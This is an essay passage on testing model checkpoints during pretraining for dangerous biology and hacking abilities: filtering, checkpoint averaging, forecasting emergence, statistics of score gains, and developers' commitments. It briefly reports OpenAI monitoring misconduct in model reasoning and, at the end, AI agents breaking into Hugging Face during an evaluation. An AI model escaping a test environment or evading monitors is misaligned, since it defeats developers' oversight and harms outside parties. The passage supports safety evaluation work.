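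The above-trend alarm is a useful check here, because relabelling the text doesn't change what the model learns from it. The alarm can fail too, but usually for different reasons, so a developer that used both counts and scores would be more likely to notice a narrow gain than one that used only one of them.

### Filtering as an alternative

A developer worried about what a model will learn from certain text can leave that text out. Filtering acts before the model has the dangerous knowledge, whereas a test can detect it only afterwards. Filtering also offers some protection if someone steals the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering did not measurably reduce general ability.

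Filtering requires the developer to know what to remove. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, said that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some frontier developers exclude viral data based on their best guess. Axios also points out that others can fine-tune a model on the excluded data if it remains on the web, which is a particular problem for models with openly available weights.

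It is also less suitable for cybersecurity, because the code and technical writing that help an attacker also help people find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A developer that wants its model to be good at this work will keep much of the material, and so will still need to test what the model has learned.

Even in biology, a filter doesn't remove the need for tests. A new source may contain hazardous text in a form the classifier doesn't recognise. If the developer uses the same classifier to count sensitive text, the filter will let that text through and the count won't trigger a test. A separate test of the model's biological knowledge could still detect what the model learned from the text, provided the developer runs the test without waiting for the count to rise.

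## Testing checkpoints during training

Staff test a model during a run by copying a checkpoint and testing the copy while the main run continues. They do this whether a compute interval or a change in the data triggers the test. The main difficulty is that an unfinished model usually performs worse than it will at the end of training, so the test can miss capabilities that the finished model will have.

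### From a saved checkpoint to a test result

A full test has five steps:

1. Choose the checkpoint. The last one before a planned change, such as the start of the late-stage mixture, is especially useful because the developer can still alter the plan.
2. Give the copy a short finishing stage, in which the learning rate falls quickly.
3. Fine-tune the copy to follow instructions and use tools. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic made this the minimum for a comprehensive assessment, along with training to make the model refuse less often.
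4. Run cheap automated tests in each dangerous field, and compare the scores with those of earlier checkpoints.
5. If a score reaches a preset warning level, bring in the costly tests, such as expert red-teaming or an uplift trial, and decide whether to pause the run.

Every checkpoint has to be prepared for testing in the same way. If one checkpoint gets a longer finishing stage than the one before it, its score may rise for that reason alone.

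Saved checkpoints also let staff find out when an unexpected ability appeared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes an efficient way to do this on runs with 154 checkpoints. The researchers tested a checkpoint in the middle, then repeated the process in the earlier half if it had the ability or the later half if it didn't. Eight tests are enough to find the first checkpoint with the ability. If that checkpoint came just after a new data source was added, the new data may have caused the change.

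The method works only if a model keeps the abilities it gains. That was true in those experiments, but not always elsewhere. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that late in training, a public model with 70 million weights partly lost the ability to continue repeated sequences.

### Why a raw checkpoint scores too low

For most of pretraining the learning rate is high, so the weights move in large steps and keep overshooting their best values. Scores rise when the rate falls and the weights settle. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open family of models, compares several learning rates. A higher rate made pretraining worse but made the last stage of training more effective by the same amount. A tester who compared raw pretraining checkpoints from two such runs would judge the model with the higher learning rate to be weaker, although both would finish training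 with equal scores.

The checkpoint also hasn't seen the late-stage mixture. *How2Everything* (2026) tests how well models write how-to procedures, a harmless relative of the skill that worries biosecurity experts. It gives these scores for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, after 1.14 million steps | 1.51 |
| End of pretraining, after 1.91 million steps | 1.59 |
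| After mid-training | 6.39 |
| After post-training | 5.96 |

The score barely moved over the last 40% of pretraining, then quadrupled in the short stage that followed. Extrapolating the pretraining trend would have missed nearly all of the gain. As with other late-stage results, part of the gain may come from the falling learning rate rather than the new data.

Post-training didn't help on this test, but it matters a lot for tasks with tools. A raw checkpoint may fail a hacking exercise only because it doesn't know how to issue a command. Brief fine-tuning fixes that, but it doesn't teach everything a long post-training stage can. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 120 billion weights, describes fine-tuning followed by three stages of reinforcement learning across 21 kinds of environment. No developer will repeat all that for each checkpoint, so a checkpoint's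 score on long tasks is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do after full post-training.

### Finishing a copy of the model early

The direct remedy is to branch off a copy of the model and lower its learning rate to near zero while the main run continues at the high rate. Longer branches use more compute. NVIDIA's run used 25 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion, so repeating that stage in full would add 20% to pretraining compute for every test. *Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that a more usual set of four shorter branches, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would add about 16% in total.

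Averaging checkpoints is much cheaper. Staff take several recent checkpoints and average each weight across them, with no further training. Let M₁ to M_N be the checkpoints, and let uⱼ be the change in the weights between checkpoint j and the next one. The average is then:

M₁ + Σ (1 − j/N) × uⱼ, for j from 1 to N − 1

An equal average of ten checkpoints keeps 90% of the change between the first and second checkpoints, 80% of the next change, and so on down to 10% of the last. This is similar to lowering the learning rate linearly, but not identical, because a lower learning rate would also have changed the path the model's weights took during training. *WSM* (2025) works out this connection in general and converts different learning rate decay schedules into the weight each checkpoint gets in the average.

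*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, compares averaging checkpoints with lowering the learning rate. The researchers took a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two copies for another 250 billion each, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run did much better than either copy at first, and about as well as the falling-rate copy later on. Averaging also raised a larger model's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, from 54.3 to 61.6.

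NVIDIA similarly found that averaging checkpoints beat individual checkpoints by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. In trials on a smaller model, averaging could beat decaying the learning rate over about 500 billion tokens, but not over 1 trillion or more. ByteDance also found that averaging widely spaced checkpoints did worse than using a single checkpoint early in training, when the weights were still changing fast.

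Averaging has a more serious flaw for data-driven jumps, because it includes checkpoints from before the data changed. ByteDance recommends a spacing of about 80 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion weights. Suppose a developer averages ten checkpoints at that spacing, and new data entered the mixture 80 billion tokens ago. Only the last checkpoint was trained on the new data, so the average contains a tenth of the change that data made to the weights. The test could therefore miss an ability the model has just gained. When the data has recently changed, testers should use a real branch, or at least test the latest checkpoint alongside the average.

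Neither averaging nor a falling learning rate can show the effect of text the model hasn't read. To measure that effect, the developer has to train a copy of the model on the planned late-stage mixture ahead of schedule. Developers already do something like this when they choose their data. NVIDIA took a checkpoint of an earlier model at 24.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, including 1 billion tokens of new multiple-choice questions, to see whether the questions helped. Such a trial uses 0.4% of the run's compute. A developer could run its virology and hacking tests on the same copies with little extra compute.

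A short branch includes less data on each topic than the real stage. If the final 5 trillion tokens include 5 billion on virology, a 100-billion-token branch with the same proportions includes only 100 million. Staff could raise virology's share to compensate, but Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies showed that a model may learn facts at a high share that it would not learn at a low one. The branch could then raise a false alarm, which is a better error for a safety test than missing a real gain.

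The planned mixture may not exist yet either. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project that kept improving its corpus during pretraining and, after 6.3 trillion tokens, switched to an updated version with more mathematics and code. A branch test before the switch could have used only the data ready at the time, so a developer working this way has to repeat the test whenever the plan changes.

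### Forecasting an ability before it appears

All these methods measure what a model can do now. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when a later model would first do better than chance on a task. They found that weak models fine-tuned on the task began to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved this point earlier still.

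They described a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E, and they fitted that change with another formula:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of data, fitted the constants k, α and C, and then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will succeed without fine-tuning. They checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they also measured how far ahead the forecast worked:

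| Task | Reach of the forecast in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, the exam across many subjects | 4.3x |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9x |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3x |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9x |

If tests are run at every 4x increase in effective compute, a forecast has to reach at least 4x ahead to cover the time until the next test. Only the MMLU forecast reached that far, and none covered a 6x buffer.

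The forecasts were also less precise than they look. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true loss, though many were much closer. In a separate trial on a hard programming test, they predicted that Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion weights, would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, after its loss fell by another 0.15 nats. On that curve, a 0.1-nat drop in loss corresponds to a two- to threefold increase in model size. A forecast could therefore count as successful and still be off by more than the 1.5x margin that Anthropic's old rule left in the worst case.

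One of their experiments tested a change in training data. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their training corpus, and the second began to beat chance on MMLU earlier. The method predicted this correctly using only the small checkpoints. Fine-tuning can therefore show that a new corpus will make an ability appear sooner, as long as the checkpoints have already trained on that corpus. A forecast from checkpoints that haven't trained on the late-stage data mixture assumes that the data will stay the same.

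Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method is also harder to use for dangerous abilities, because someone has to write and guard worked examples of the dangerous task, often at least a few hundred.

Other forecasting methods avoid fine-tuning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) surveys several, including PassUntil, which estimates how likely a model is to solve each task even when the chance is tiny. This helps because an ordinary test can't distinguish a model with no chance of solving a task from one that is close to solving it. If a model fails all of 100 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts at 3% has a 78% chance of at least one success. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would be a strong warning,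 but it would look like no change on an ordinary test.

Howe trained 30 tiny language models on an artificial language and looked inside them for an early sign of the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A simpler component, which identifies the previous token, always formed before that ability. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training, compared with 50 steps for an alarm tuned to the training loss.

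Howe also tested the alarm on models that could never gain the ability, which few such studies do. It gave no false alarms in the first artificial language. In a second language, where knowing the previous token was useful on its own, it went off in all 10 runs where the ability was blocked. Adding a second sign from the model's behaviour brought false alarms back to zero. In separate experiments, alarms that he had tuned to stay quiet on ordinary runs no longer gave advance warning when he changed the training method. Howe worked alone, with very small models and an ability whose precursor researchers already understood. Nobody has identified such a precursor for planning a laboratory procedure. Still, these failures matter because a new data mixture is a change of training method, so a developer would have to recalibrate an internal alarm just when they needed it to detect a sudden gain.

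### How large a gain has to be

Scores vary by chance, so a tester has to know how large a difference between two checkpoints must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a model answers half of n independent questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/n), and the difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of √(0.5/n). With 500 questions in each set, that is 3.2 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points is about 1.6 standard errors. With 2,000 questions in each set, the standard error halves and the same gain is about 3.2 standard errors.

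Using the same questions for both checkpoints makes the comparison much sharper. Two unrelated models that each get half the answers right will disagree on about half the questions. Two checkpoints of one model agree far more often, and the questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. Suppose the later checkpoint gains 10% of the questions and loses 5%. The standard error is then √((0.15 − 0.05²)/n), which gives these results for a gain of 5 points:

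| Number of questions | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 standard errors | 1.3 standard errors |
| 500 | 1.6 standard errors | 2.9 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 3.2 standard errors | 5.8 standard errors |

Here, reusing the same questions helps more than tripling their number. But a fixed set can leak into the training text, or staff can start choosing training data that raises scores on it, so a developer should keep some questions in reserve.

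Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose staff test four checkpoints in five fields and raise the alarm when a score gain reaches 1.64 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Cutting that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 2.8 standard errors. A true gain of 5 points would then set off the alarm only 11% of the time if each checkpoint answered a different set of 500 questions, 54% of the time if they all answered the same 500, and 64% of the time if each answered a different set of 2,000.

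Checking each alarm on a fresh set of questions is often better than raising the bar. If staff keep the lower bar and do this, both results will be false in only 0.25% of comparisons (0.05 × 0.05), the same rate as with the higher bar. They need the extra questions only after a first alarm.

Scores also move up and down from one checkpoint to the next, and adding more questions can't remove this noise. If it has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5-point gain on 2,000 different questions falls from 3.2 standard errors to 1.9. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how an open model's developers measured this noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier run. They replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could, and dropped some yes-or-no tests because models tended to swing between favouring one answer and the other. They considered predicting what code will do an important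 skill, but took the test for it out of their average because it was too noisy. That makes sense for tracking general progress, but a developer testing for a dangerous skill would have to keep the noisy test and run it more often.

Small tests can make new training data look more useful than it is. In NVIDIA's trial, the extra multiple-choice questions raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 56.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved one more problem, 17 instead of 16.

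A developer that tests many snapshots of a model and reports the highest score will also tend to overstate the model's capability. If ten equally capable snapshots each answer 500 questions and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Overstating capability is the more cautious error, but it means staff can't compare that score with a single result from the previous model.

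### What companies have promised to check during training

If Anthropic lacked the security that one of its models needed, its 2025 policy required it to monitor other models during pretraining and pause training of any that reached "1x or more in Effective Compute" relative to that model. Anthropic could resume training once it had put the stronger security in place and established that it was sufficient for the paused model, even if the safeguards for public release weren't ready.

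The rule would have triggered the pause late if Anthropic had compared a raw checkpoint with a model that had finished pretraining, because the high learning rate would have made the new model look weaker. Like the 4x rule, this rule could also have missed a gain in biology alone, because Anthropic planned to use the same averaged measure.

OpenAI's recent promises focus on reinforcement learning (RL). It wants safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigating incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

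By August 2026, OpenAI had held back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. By November, it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and was checking during training how reliably its monitors could spot misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions.

Most of these checks measure whether the model behaves well, not what it is able to do, and new data could teach a well-behaved model a great deal of virology. But a rule that pauses a run until the paperwork is complete gives staff a fixed time to test the latest checkpoint for dangerous abilities as well. Testing is also easier during RL, because the model already follows instructions and uses tools.

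### Testing more often as a model becomes more capable

In a short LessWrong post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) argued that the gaps between tests should shrink as a run approaches the level of the best existing model. He suggested shortening them exponentially after 10²² FLOP and stopping the run automatically if a score jumps or suggests that the model will go far beyond the frontier. He also wrote that a developer with a better dataset or algorithm should first train with much less compute than the frontier model used, then pause and check how much the model had improved.

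More frequent tests leave more room in the worst case. With a 6x buffer, cutting the interval between tests from a 4x increase in effective compute to a 1.25x increase raises that room from 1.5x to 4.8x.

The rule doesn't work as written because it sets no minimum interval. If the first interval is a doubling of compute and each later one is half as long on a logarithmic scale, the intervals are 2x, 1.41x, 1.19x and so on. The developer would then face an endless series of tests before reaching four times the starting compute. Starting small is also an unreliable way to check new data, since small trials don't always predict how large models will behave, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out.

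The automatic stop could halt an ordinary run near its end, because scores usually jump when the learning rate begins to fall. Comparing each finished branch with the previous finished one would avoid this, because the learning rate has fallen in the same way in both.

Testing more often takes more compute. If a run increases effective compute 16-fold, testing at every 1.25x increase requires 12 tests, compared with 2 at every 4x increase. In a run of 25 trillion tokens, 12 tests that each use a branch of 100 billion tokens would add 4.8% to the training compute, and branches of 500 billion would add 24%. Testing averaged checkpoints instead would add almost no compute beyond the tests themselves.

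Delay is the harder limit. Twelve comprehensive assessments lasting a month each would take a year, longer than many developers would wait for the whole run. Only automated tests can be run this often, and they are weakest on the practical skills that matter most. Developers do sometimes accept delays for safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security after the Hugging Face incident caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. But those costs came from security and monitoring rather than checkpoint tests, and a competitor that skips a checkpoint test saves time immediately.

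Testing a model's hacking skills more often also gives it more chances to escape. To find out what a checkpoint can do, staff train it to refuse less, give it tools and set it dangerous tasks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of this kind. A developer therefore needs secure test environments before it shortens the interval between tests.
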